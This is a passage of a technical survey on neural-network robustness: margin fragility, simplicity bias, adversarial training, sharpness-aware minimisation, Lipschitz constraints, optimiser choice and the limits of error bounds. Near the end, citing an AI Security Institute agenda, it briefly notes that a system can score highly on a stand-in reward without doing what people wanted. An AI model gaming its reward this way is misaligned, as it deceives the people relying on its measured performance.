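The network without thresholds has smaller weights, so it does better on the margin problem, but it is more fragile. At each training input, the other 99 neurons are exactly at the point of switching on. Adding 0.4 to the 50 coordinates of the opposite class moves the output from 1 to −1, and the size of this change is only 0.4 × √50, or 2.8. In the network with thresholds, those neurons stay off until their coordinates exceed 5. With 10,000 inputs built the same way, the network with thresholds would withstand changes of up to 50, while a change of 2.8 would still make the network without thresholds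 misclassify.

### Provably fragile networks

Vardi and colleagues go on to prove that every stationary point of the margin problem is fragile under certain conditions. The network has two layers with ReLU activations. The inputs have length √d, where d is their dimension, and are nearly orthogonal to each other. The number of examples m is at most (d + 1)/(3(q + 1)), where q is the largest inner product between two inputs, ignoring its sign. If each class makes up at least a fixed share of the examples, a single perturbation of size about √(d/m) flips the prediction on all of them. It is a multiple of

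y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + y_m x_m

subtracted from examples with label 1 and added to those with label −1. It depends only on the data, so it fools every network that gradient flow might reach, whatever its width or starting weights.

The proof relies on the fact that each neuron's weights at a stationary point are a combination of the training inputs that activate it. Subtracting the perturbation from an example with label 1 therefore lowers the input to every neuron that pushes the output up and raises the input to every neuron that pushes it down. All m examples contribute, so a larger m allows a smaller perturbation.

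In experiments with random inputs and labels, Vardi and colleagues found the same weakness with up to d^1.5 examples, well beyond the theorem's limit. A single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the network's prediction for every example on the margin, and these examples made up at least 92 per cent of the training set. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

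These results concern only training examples, while *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) covers new inputs. It assumes that the data form k clusters, each with one label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, and the spread in each direction has a standard deviation of at most 1. The number of clusters is also limited, to roughly √d when the centres are placed randomly and the spread is the largest allowed. The training set needs at least k(ln d)² examples, which is enough to include every cluster.

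If gradient flow brings the average loss over n training examples below 1/n, it converges in direction to a network that, with high probability, has a small error on new data, regardless of the network's width. But a single perturbation of order √(d/k) flips almost all of that network's predictions on new inputs, provided each class has a large enough share of the clusters.

A robust network of the same form exists, with one neuron for each cluster. The neuron for the cluster with centre μ computes ReLU(4μ·x/d − 2), which equals 2 at μ and 0 at the other centres. Flipping this network's prediction takes a change larger than √d/8. The trained network responds to all k cluster directions at once, so an adversary can combine a small change along each of them. When the clusters are tight, even a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is more robust than the trained network.

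### A changed activation

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, study similar clusters and find that the outcome depends on the activation. They use orthogonal centres of length 1 and replace ReLU(w·x) with

ReLU(w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

which is the ordinary ReLU when p = 1. If the starting weights are tiny, neurons first rotate and only later grow. For a neuron that pushes towards the positive class, this rotation roughly increases the sum of (u·μ)^p over the positive clusters that activate it, where u is the neuron's direction.

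Suppose there are nine positive clusters. A neuron pointing at their average has u·μ = 1/3 for each cluster, while a neuron pointing at one centre has u·μ = 1 for that cluster and zero for the rest. With p = 1, the sum of (u·μ)^p over the clusters is 3 for the average and 1 for the single centre, so the average is favoured. With p = 3, the sums are 1/3 and 1, so neurons tend to specialise in single clusters.

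A classifier built on class averages fails at perturbations of about 1/√K, where K is the total number of clusters, or about 0.1 for 100 clusters. A classifier with separate neurons for each cluster withstands perturbations of almost √2/2, or about 0.71. No classifier can do better, because clusters with opposite labels are only about √2 apart.

Experiments with ten clusters supported the claim that training reaches these two classifiers, but in 2024 it was still a conjecture. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) then proved that training reaches the robust classifier for p > 2, squared-error loss, tight clusters and small, balanced starting weights. It cites work done after the conjecture that proves training reaches the ReLU classifier. In a test with 20 clusters, neither adding layers to the ReLU network nor switching to tanh restored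 robustness.

The changed activation also made networks more robust when classifying MNIST digits as odd or even, without lowering accuracy. But the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the cluster theory does not fully explain the improvement.

### Slow progress towards a robust boundary

Lyu and Li suggest that longer training might improve robustness, because the margin keeps growing. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) shows how slow this improvement can be, even when the parameter margin and robustness agree. The paper considers the network ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂), trained on two examples, x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label 1. The most robust boundary is at zero.

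Once each neuron responds to only one example, the boundary lies at (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂). The numerator approaches a constant set by the starting weights, while the denominator grows only like ln t, where t is the number of steps. For almost every start, the boundary's distance from zero therefore shrinks like 1/ln t. If it takes 1,000 steps to reach some distance, it takes about a million to reach half that distance and about 10¹² to reach a quarter of it. Smorodinsky and colleagues think larger networks are unlikely to be faster, but they prove the rate only for this network.

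### Simplicity bias

Networks can also be fragile because they rely on too few features. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features each predict the label perfectly but differ in simplicity. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs if it uses only that feature. In one dataset, one coordinate separates the classes with a single cut. Along each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces.

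To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values across examples, which removed its information about the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the others changed neither its predictions nor its confidence, even when there were 249 complex features and only one simple one. When the simple feature was missing, the networks learned the complex ones and reached perfect accuracy.

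The same thing happened with images. Each image had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100 per cent accuracy using only the digit, even though a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4 per cent. Such a network fails if the digits stop matching the photographs. An adversary can also easily attack it through the digit. In one attack, 99.3 per cent of the perturbation fell there.

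Simplicity bias can also raise error on ordinary test data. When the simple coordinate could predict only 95 per cent of labels and the others still predicted every label, networks reached about 95 per cent test accuracy and did not use the better features. Shah and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer, trained on a simplified dataset, relies almost entirely on the simple feature, even when the complex feature separates the classes by a much wider margin.

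These demonstrations use artificial combinations of features, which Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute to the lack of a general, rigorous definition of a feature. This makes it hard to tell how much of the fragility of networks trained on natural images has the same cause. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), however, reports harm without an obvious shortcut. Simplicity bias can disadvantage a group whose examples are more complex for the model, even when the data is balanced.

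### The law of robustness

Some networks may be too small to be robust, whatever training does. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider models with p parameters that fit n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise level. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the Lipschitz constant of such a model (the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input) is at least

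√(nd/p)

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) lists three conditions for the theorem. The labels must contain noise. The model's parameters must be bounded, and its output must change smoothly with them. The input distribution must satisfy isoperimetry or be a mixture of distributions that do. Isoperimetry means that any function with Lipschitz constant L stays within roughly L/√d of its average on most inputs.

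The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the labels are random zeros and ones. By isoperimetry, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L takes at least one of these two values with probability below about e^(−d/L²). The chance that it fits all n labels is therefore about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent about e^p distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithmic factors, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². Solving for L gives the law that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

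For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072. With the 1.65 million parameters of small Inception, the formula gives √93, or nearly 10. Lowering this to 1 would take about 154 million parameters. These figures show only the scaling, because they leave out the constants. They also treat every pixel value as a separate dimension, although real images vary in far fewer ways. About n parameters are generally enough to fit noisy labels, but a smooth fit needs about nd.

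The size given by the law is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Frei and colleagues point out that their networks stay fragile at any parameter count because training does not find the robust solution. The Lipschitz constant also measures the network's steepest change over all inputs, which may occur far from any typical input. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) notes that the 2021 proof is for regression. A classifier's output needs only the correct sign, so dividing it by ten lowers the Lipschitz constant without changing any prediction.

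### Which examples gain at the edge of stability

The step size also affects which examples a network learns. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a network with two hidden layers on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and trucks, using full batches and a squared-error loss. When the sharpness reached 2/η, they continued training two copies of the network. They kept the step size at 0.01 for one copy, which stayed at the edge of stability, and halved it for the other, which left the edge for a while. They compared the copies' progress on four groups of 50 training images, allowing for the difference in step size.

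| Group | Images | Effect of staying at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Inliers | Close to the class average | Slower learning |
| Boundary points | Similar to images from both classes | Slower learning |
| Input outliers | Shifted far from the class average, with correct labels | Faster learning |
| Output outliers | Close to a class average, with wrong labels | Faster learning |

At the edge of stability, oscillation pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. A group of training examples benefits if this push also lowers its own loss, which requires the group's gradient to line up with the sharpest direction and stay large. When Kwag and colleagues shifted the input outliers by the same distance in random directions, the outliers' gradients no longer lined up and their advantage largely disappeared. With cross-entropy loss, where gradients shrink once the network is confident, only the mislabelled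 images still benefited.

Staying at the edge can therefore help or harm robustness, depending on the data. On images of cats and dogs, the boundary points dominated the sharpest direction, and the run at the edge was more accurate under attack on 50 ambiguous test images. When the researchers moved the input outliers further out, the outliers dominated that direction instead, and the run that had left the edge did better. Each comparison used a single random seed. The trade-off also weakened with more classes. On small ImageNet images with five or ten classes, every group learned faster after the step size was cut.

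## Changes to the optimiser and the training objective that aim at robustness

Ordinary training minimises the loss on unaltered examples, so its objective does not directly penalise a network for being easy to attack. The most direct remedy is to train the network on examples altered by such attacks.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the loss ℓ on each example with the loss after the worst change δ that an attacker could make to the input within a limit r:

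minimise over θ the average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y)]

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact solution. If the attacker can change each pixel by up to r, the most damaging attack moves every pixel by r in the direction that lowers y(w·x), reducing it by r times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose an image has 3,072 pixel values, every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and r is 8/255, or about 0.03. The attack lowers y(w·x) by about 0.96, whereas random changes of the same size would typically alter it by less than 0.02.

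Deep networks have no such formula, so adversarial training searches for a damaging change by gradient ascent on the pixels, pulling the image back whenever it goes past the limit. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) report in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* that training with ten ascent steps per example takes about ten times the usual computation. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, this accuracy fell from 94.5 per cent to between 84.5 and 89.2 per cent, depending on the kind of attack used in training.

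#### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can also go on too long. In 2020, Rice and colleagues reported a pattern they called robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall after a certain point while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising.

*Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022) uses algorithmic stability, or how little one training example affects the result, to study why adversarial training generalises so much worse than ordinary training. An earlier stability bound for adversarial training was proportional to ηT/n, for T steps of size η on n examples. This bound could not explain the difference, because ordinary training on convex losses has a bound of the same form.

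The worst attack can change abruptly as the weights change. In the linear classifier, the sign of a pixel's weight determines whether the attacker makes that pixel brighter or darker. When the weight passes through zero, the attack on the pixel reverses, and with logistic loss, the gradient for that weight can jump by as much as 2r. The 2022 analysis therefore assumes only approximate smoothness, which lets the gradient differ by up to a fixed amount c even between nearly identical weights.

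In the stability proof for SGD on smooth convex losses, steps on a shared example do not move the two runs apart. If the gradient can jump by c, each of these steps can push them apart by ηc. For a loss with Lipschitz constant L, the limit on the expected generalisation gap becomes

2L²ηT/n + LcηT

The first term is the ordinary one and shrinks as the dataset grows. The second grows with training time, regardless of dataset size. With L = 1, η = 0.01 and c = 0.001, one pass over 50,000 examples adds 0.02 to the first term and 0.5 to the second. A stronger attack allows larger jumps, which increases c. This calculation gives an upper bound for convex losses, so it identifies a possible cause of robust overfitting but does not prove that deep networks overfit for this reason.

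Uniform stability must also hold for every possible dataset. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) instead derives a bound that depends on the data distribution, so the bound can reflect the effect of tampering with the training data to make adversarial training fail.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) perturbs the weights instead of the inputs. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, start from a bound that holds with high probability under some technical conditions:

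expected loss at w ≤ [max over ‖e‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + e)] + h(‖w‖²/ρ²)

Here L is the training loss and h is an increasing function. The bound has the same structure as a PAC-Bayes bound for a network with Gaussian noise in its weights and a prior centred on zero, where the divergence is proportional to ‖w‖² divided by the squared spread of the noise. The worst loss within distance ρ replaces the average loss under noise. Foret and colleagues then use ordinary weight decay in place of h, because the exact form of h depends heavily on the proof. SAM therefore minimises an objective inspired by a bound, but training with it does not produce a certificate.

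#### The two-step update

Finding the worst nearby weights exactly would take too much computation. For a small change e, the loss is approximately L(w) + e·∇L(w), which is largest when e points along the gradient. This gives two steps:

e = ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖

w → w − η∇L(w + e)

The first step moves the weights w a distance ρ uphill and computes the gradient there. The second uses that gradient to update the original weights. The exact derivative has another term, because the uphill move e depends on w. Foret and colleagues leave it out to save computation, and including it made the results worse in an initial experiment.

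A Taylor expansion shows why the update favours flat regions. With H as the Hessian, the gradient at the higher point is approximately

∇L(w) + ρH∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖

which is the gradient of L + ρ‖∇L‖. SAM therefore penalises steep slopes, and these surround sharp minima. In the two-parameter network with loss ½(ab − 1)², a move of length 0.05 from the minimum at (10, 0.1) can raise the loss to about 0.125. The same move from (1, 1) can raise it only to about 0.0026.

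Each update in sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) needs two gradients instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation. The variant LookSAM computes the extra gradient only once every few steps and reuses part of it in between. If it does so every five steps, the added computation falls from 100 to 20 per cent.

#### Accuracy on ordinary test data

SAM still did better than SGD when Foret and colleagues gave SGD up to twice as many passes over the data to compensate for SAM's extra computation. In a wide residual network with strong data augmentation, SAM lowered the test error from 2.2 to 1.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 16.1 to 12.8 per cent on CIFAR-100. It also handled wrong training labels about as well as methods designed for that purpose. These gains were on new data from the same source as the training data, so they do not establish robustness.

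#### Accuracy under attack

Zhang and colleagues tested an 18-layer residual network against attacks that could change an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 32/255, or about 0.125.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 94.5 | 31.7 | 76.5 | 11.4 |
| Adam | 93.9 | 13.9 | 76.0 | 3.4 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 | 51.8 | 78.7 | 25.4 |
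| Adversarial training, total change up to 128/255 | 89.2 | 84.8 | 64.2 | 57.5 |
| Adversarial training, each pixel up to 8/255 | 84.5 | 79.5 | 58.3 | 52.4 |

On CIFAR-10, SAM raised accuracy under attack by 20 percentage points without lowering accuracy on unaltered images. But the attacks were weak, as they could change an image by only a quarter of the Euclidean distance allowed during the first kind of adversarial training. Even mild adversarial training protected the network much better than SAM. On CIFAR-100, training against changes of at most 1/255 per pixel gave 72.1 per cent accuracy on unaltered images and 58.6 per cent under attack. The SAM run that best resisted the attack, with ρ = 0.5, gave 77.8 per cent on unaltered images and 30.1 per cent under attack.

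Zhang and colleagues explain SAM's gain by noting that a layer computes Wx, so changes to W and x can have similar effects on its output, and tolerance of one may bring some tolerance of the other. They analyse a linear classifier with one robust feature, which a small attack cannot reverse, and many weak features of average strength m, which it can. Adversarial training with limit r multiplies the relative weight on the robust feature by m/(m − r), while SAM multiplies it by about 1 + 2ρ²/3. With m = 0.1 and r = 0.05, adversarial training doubles this weight, while SAM with ρ = 0.4 raises it by only about 11 per cent. The analysis predicts the direction of the effect correctly, but it does little to explain a gain of 20 points in a deep network.

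SAM also made attacks less successful against a small language model that classified film reviews. The success rate fell from 22.7 to 17.1 per cent for one word-substitution attack and from 84.1 to 74.5 per cent for another.

#### Corrupted images and shifted data

SAM showed no clear advantage over SGD on corrupted images, such as blurred or foggy ones. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Zhang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 32.6 per cent for SAM and 34.9 per cent for SGD. Two variants of SAM did slightly better than SGD, at 36.7 and 36.3 per cent.

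Adversarial training scored 15.7 to 23.1 per cent on the same images, well below ordinary SGD. Resistance to an attacker's small changes therefore did not extend to fog and snow.

Schapiro and Zhao (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested SAM on four small datasets whose test data came from a different source than the training data. They report that SAM beat Adam by an average of 4.76 per cent in relative terms; the average gain in accuracy was 3.4 percentage points. About two-thirds of the total gain came from one dataset, in which the test digits were brighter than the training digits. On digits rotated by 60 degrees, accuracy rose only from 25.3 to 26.1 per cent, which is within the variation between runs.

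The SAM runs also used ten times the learning rate of the Adam runs and computed twice as many gradients. Some of the gain may come from these differences.

#### Whether flatness explains the benefit

If SAM worked only by finding flat minima, flatter networks should generally perform better on test data. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested this using adaptive sharpness, which scales each perturbation by the size of the weight and so avoids the rescaling objection. Among 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, the flattest tended to have the highest test error when the outputs were not normalised.

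"A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization" compared 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. The flatter versions did worse on sketches and other unusual images. Higher learning rates during fine-tuning made the models flatter, but also moved them further from pretrained features that had been robust. Flatness was a poor guide to robustness here because it partly reflected the learning rate.

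Wen and colleagues show that whether the flattest networks generalise can depend on small details of the architecture. Their inputs are lists of 1s and −1s, and the label is the product of the first two entries. In a two-layer ReLU network without thresholds, every flattest solution generalises if there is enough data. With thresholds, an equally flat network can memorise the training data by giving each example its own neuron, and it then fails on almost every new input. SAM also fails to generalise with this architecture. With a simplified form of layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden layer's output to a fixed length, some of the flattest networks still memorise, but SAM finds one that generalises. Flatness alone therefore cannot explain SAM's success in this case.

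### Limiting the Lipschitz constant

Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant bounds how much its output can change for any input change of a given size, whereas testing against known attacks cannot rule out a stronger attack.

Suppose layer i magnifies differences by at most Kᵢ. Two inputs a distance d apart are at most K₁d apart after the first layer, K₁K₂d after the second, and so on. The constant K for the whole network is therefore at most the product of the constants for its layers. The constant for multiplication by a matrix is the matrix's spectral norm, and ReLU doesn't increase the bound because it never magnifies differences. Ten layers with spectral norm 2 give a bound of 1,024, which falls to 1 if every layer's spectral norm is reduced to 1.

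#### A certified radius

The Lipschitz bound gives each prediction a certified radius, within which no change to the input can alter it. Let m be the margin, meaning the difference between the highest class score and the second highest. A change δ to the input moves the list of scores by at most K‖δ‖. The difference between two scores can change by at most √2 times as much, because one score can fall while the other rises. The prediction therefore cannot change if

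‖δ‖ < m/(√2K)

With a margin of 2 and K = 10, the radius is 0.14. An attack limited to a distance of 0.125, as in the table above, could not change this prediction. Dividing all the scores by ten would divide both m and K by ten and leave the radius the same, so a small Lipschitz constant is useful only if the margins stay large relative to it.

#### Lipschitz-constrained transformers

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) controls the spectral norms of the weight matrices throughout training. The Muon optimiser makes this easier because the spectral norm of each update is at most the learning rate η. If weight decay first multiplies a matrix of norm s by 1 − ηλ, its norm after the update is at most (1 − ηλ)s + η. This bound equals s when s = 1/λ, so a weight decay of λ = 0.1 keeps any norm that starts below 10 from rising above 10. The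 paper also introduces methods that shrink only the largest singular values.

Two small fully connected networks were each about 45 per cent accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The constrained network had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, and the other had a bound of 7,618.8. The constrained network kept more of its accuracy as the attacks grew stronger. At equal margins, its certified radius would be 500 times larger, but it was less confident on unaltered images.

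Transformers are harder to constrain because standard attention, which combines information from different tokens, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Residual connections also add a layer's input to its output, which can double the Lipschitz bound at every layer. Newhouse and colleagues rescaled the attention, replaced the residual sums with weighted averages and removed layer normalisation. They trained language models with 145 million parameters and measured their next-token accuracy.

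| Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard model) | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

Limiting the Lipschitz constant to 10 nearly halved the accuracy. Matching the standard model took four times as much data and a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to certify anything in practice. The true Lipschitz constant is probably far smaller, because the bound is a product across layers that would be reached only if every layer magnified the same change as much as it can. On one batch of text, the largest internal value in the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard model. Such small values help to explain why the constrained models trained without the usual stabilising devices, but they do not guarantee that the models' predictions are robust.

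### Choosing the optimiser for the solution it finds

The choice of optimiser affects which solution a network reaches as well as how quickly it trains. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers should therefore design optimisers to produce solutions with particular properties, instead of judging them mainly on speed. They think this is especially relevant to large pretrained models, because developers who cannot change a model's architecture can still choose how to fine-tune it.

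Pascanu and colleagues illustrate their argument with forgetting. A small network learned three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. It forgot less of the earlier versions when trained with Shampoo than with SGD or AdamW. Shampoo accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others, while AdamW scales each weight separately. The features learned with Shampoo also occupied fewer dimensions, which may leave more room for later tasks. Pascanu and colleagues compare these examples to thought experiments, and the networks were too small to show what would happen in a large model.

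#### SGD and Adam

Gradient-trained networks often rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, find that networks trained with Adam do this less than those trained with SGD. In their main example, one class forms a cluster on the left, and the other forms two, at the upper right and lower right. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the left cluster.

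Gradient descent with very small steps provably learns a straight decision boundary, while sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, learns a bent one. If the gradient for a neuron is (1, 0.1), gradient descent moves it mostly horizontally, but sign descent moves it equally far horizontally and vertically. The weaker vertical feature therefore has more influence under sign descent. The proof assumes unlimited data, a fixed output layer and a linear loss, but the difference also appeared in experiments without these assumptions.

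Adam's advantage over SGD was largest when a shortcut stopped working. Vasudeva and colleagues reused the images of digits above cars and trucks, but the digit matched the vehicle's label in only 95 per cent of training images. On the group of test images that each network classified least accurately, accuracy was 0.8 per cent with SGD and 14.2 per cent with Adam. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised these figures to 71.0 and 84.7 per cent, so both networks had learned more about the vehicles than they originally used. Adam also had higher accuracy on the worst group in four established benchmarks of photographs and text.

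The gain on ordinary test data in the cluster example was only about 0.3 percentage points. Vasudeva and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for simple features can sometimes help on data from the same source as the training data. Adam's advantage also does not extend to attacks. In the CIFAR-10 results above, the network trained with SGD was more than twice as accurate under attack as the one trained with Adam.

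#### Muon

If the singular values of a layer's gradient are 10 and 0.1, gradient descent moves 100 times as far along the first direction as along the second, but Muon moves about equally far along both. This could help with rare cases, which often contribute little to the average gradient.

*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) studies this effect on data in which some classes are much rarer than others. A simplified version of Muon generalised better to minority groups early in training, and experiments with Muon itself showed the same trend. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) summarises these results alongside work on text in which Muon learned rare classes better than Adam and common ones equally well. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) reports that Muon's features withstood corrupted inputs and transferred to new tasks better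 than those from Adam or SGD.

However, *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) finds that learning every feature at once can be a disadvantage. SGD learns features one by one, starting with the strongest, and this order can act as a useful curriculum. In one setting with spurious features (ones that predict the label only in the training data), optimisers with this simplicity bias did better than those without it.

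This need not contradict the results for Adam. If the misleading feature is the simplest one, as with the digits above the vehicles, an optimiser that also learns other features has an advantage. If the reliable feature is the strongest and the misleading ones are weak, an optimiser that learns all features equally may produce a model that relies too much on the misleading ones. Designers would need to know which case they face before choosing an optimiser for robustness.

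Different goals can also favour conflicting feature properties. Work on Muon links better transfer to features that occupy more dimensions, whereas Pascanu and colleagues link less forgetting to features that occupy fewer.

### Pre-training choices and fine-tuning

Language models usually go through at least two stages of training. Pre-training teaches a model to predict large amounts of text, and fine-tuning then adjusts its weights for purposes such as following instructions. Fine-tuning can damage abilities the model learned in pre-training. If the pre-training loss has Hessian H at a minimum, moving the weights from there by a small v raises that loss by about ½vᵀHv, so a model pretrained to a flatter minimum should lose less of its earlier ability for the same amount of fine-tuning.

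Longer pre-training can make a model more fragile in this sense. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model, pre-trained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored over 2 per cent worse on several standard benchmarks. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining and attribute it to the weights becoming more sensitive to changes of any kind.

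The learning-rate schedule may be part of the cause. Training at the edge of stability holds sharpness near 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so lowering η allows sharpness to rise. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) looked for this effect in five language models by adding random noise to their weights and measuring how much their predictions changed. Two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM 3B, were trained at a constant learning rate before a final decay. Their sensitivity to the noise stayed flat during the constant phase and rose sharply once the decay began. The developers chose when to start the decay, so this timing is fairly good evidence that the decay caused the rise.

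*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models whose learning rate never decayed did worse on pre-training measures but better after fine-tuning on example answers. A developer who chooses the learning-rate schedule by the loss at the end of pre-training could therefore end up with a worse final model.

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests several ways to keep the pretrained model flat. SAM, higher peak learning rates and shorter decay periods all reduced forgetting for a given amount of learning during fine-tuning, though they did not always improve the pretrained model. They lowered the curvature along the directions in which fine-tuning moved the weights, which is the curvature the formula above depends on. They also reduced the damage from compressing the weights.

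Using SAM for all of pre-training would roughly double the computation. In a study of OLMo2-1B, a short SAM phase late in pre-training was enough to reduce forgetting, both after further training and after rounding the weights to 4 bits. The study covered supervised fine-tuning and compression, but left open whether flatter models also forget less under reinforcement learning or preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between answers.

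## What a guarantee on average error leaves uncovered

A tight generalisation bound limits how often a model will fail on new examples from the same source as its training data. People who deploy the model also need to know what happens when the data change, when someone attacks it, and when one failure does far more harm than another.

### How deployment breaks the assumptions

Zhu and colleagues computed certificates for language models after reinforcement learning. These certificates depend on the typical assumptions that the tasks come independently from one fixed source and that a program can score every answer on a scale with a fixed minimum and maximum.

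Failures are not independent when they share a cause. If a thousand users paste in the same faulty prompt, the model may fail a thousand times. An agent that misreads a file early in a task can also carry the mistake into every later step. Zhu and colleagues allow for dependence between steps by treating a whole multi-step task as one example. But their theorem requires the environment to behave predictably, or at least have randomness that follows a fixed distribution, so it does not cover a live web service that changes between training and use.

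The source changes too, because users bring new kinds of work to a model once they learn what it can do.

Developers often can't compute the loss that matters. Tests can check computer code, but no similar test can check whether medical advice is sound, so developers train on stand-ins such as a second model's ratings. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that a system can score highly on a stand-in without doing what people wanted. A bound on the score doesn't cover this failure. Even for code, if a model's programs are guaranteed to pass their tests 90 per cent of the time, but a tenth of the passing programs are wrong, the true success rate may be only 81 per cent.

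### The arithmetic of rare failures

An error rate of 0.1 per cent would be excellent on most benchmarks, but over a million actions it means about 1,000 failures. Showing that a rate is far lower takes a great deal of testing. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, a tester therefore needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total, with no other failures.

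Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. At that rate, a system that takes a million actions has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once. For this chance to fall to 5 per cent, the rate must be below about 5 in 100 million, and showing that takes about 58 million trials without a failure.

A bound computed from training data needs even more examples, because it includes a penalty for the choice of model. For a model with a 1,440-bit description and no training errors, the sharper PAC-Bayes inequality requires about a billion examples to bound the error rate below one in a million.

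The trials must also be independent. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 prompts 3,000 times each, and the prompt almost entirely determines whether the model fails. The three million trials then provide little more evidence than 1,000 would, and can at best show that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent.

Average error also counts every failure equally. In AISI's example, a typo in a hospital discharge note would count as much as a recommendation of a hundredfold overdose. A loss function can give the overdose more weight, but the margin of a standard bound grows in proportion to the range of the loss. With 10,000 test examples and losses between 0 and 1, the margin is 0.012. If an overdose counts as a million typos, the margin becomes 12,000 typos per action, which is too wide to be useful.

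### When the source of the data changes

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound for a classifier that trains on one source of data and then works on another. It applies to yes-or-no classification. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in a class with VC dimension V satisfies

error on new source ≤ error on old source + ½D + 4√[(2V ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m] + λ

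The error on the old source is the quantity that ordinary bounds limit.

D is the divergence between the two sources. ½D is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between how often the pair disagrees on old inputs and how often it disagrees on new ones. D can be estimated from m unlabelled examples of each source, and the square-root term allows for sampling error in that estimate.

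The joint error λ is the lowest sum of errors on the two sources that any single classifier in the class can achieve.

The proof compares the trained classifier with the one that achieves λ. When the trained classifier is wrong on a new input, either the other classifier is wrong too or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on new inputs exceeds their rate on old inputs by at most ½D, and they can disagree on an old input only if one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound. If a road-sign classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of old photographs, ½D is 5 percentage points and λ is 2 percentage points, its error on the new source is at most 8 per cent, plus the sampling term.

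#### Why the terms are hard to know in advance

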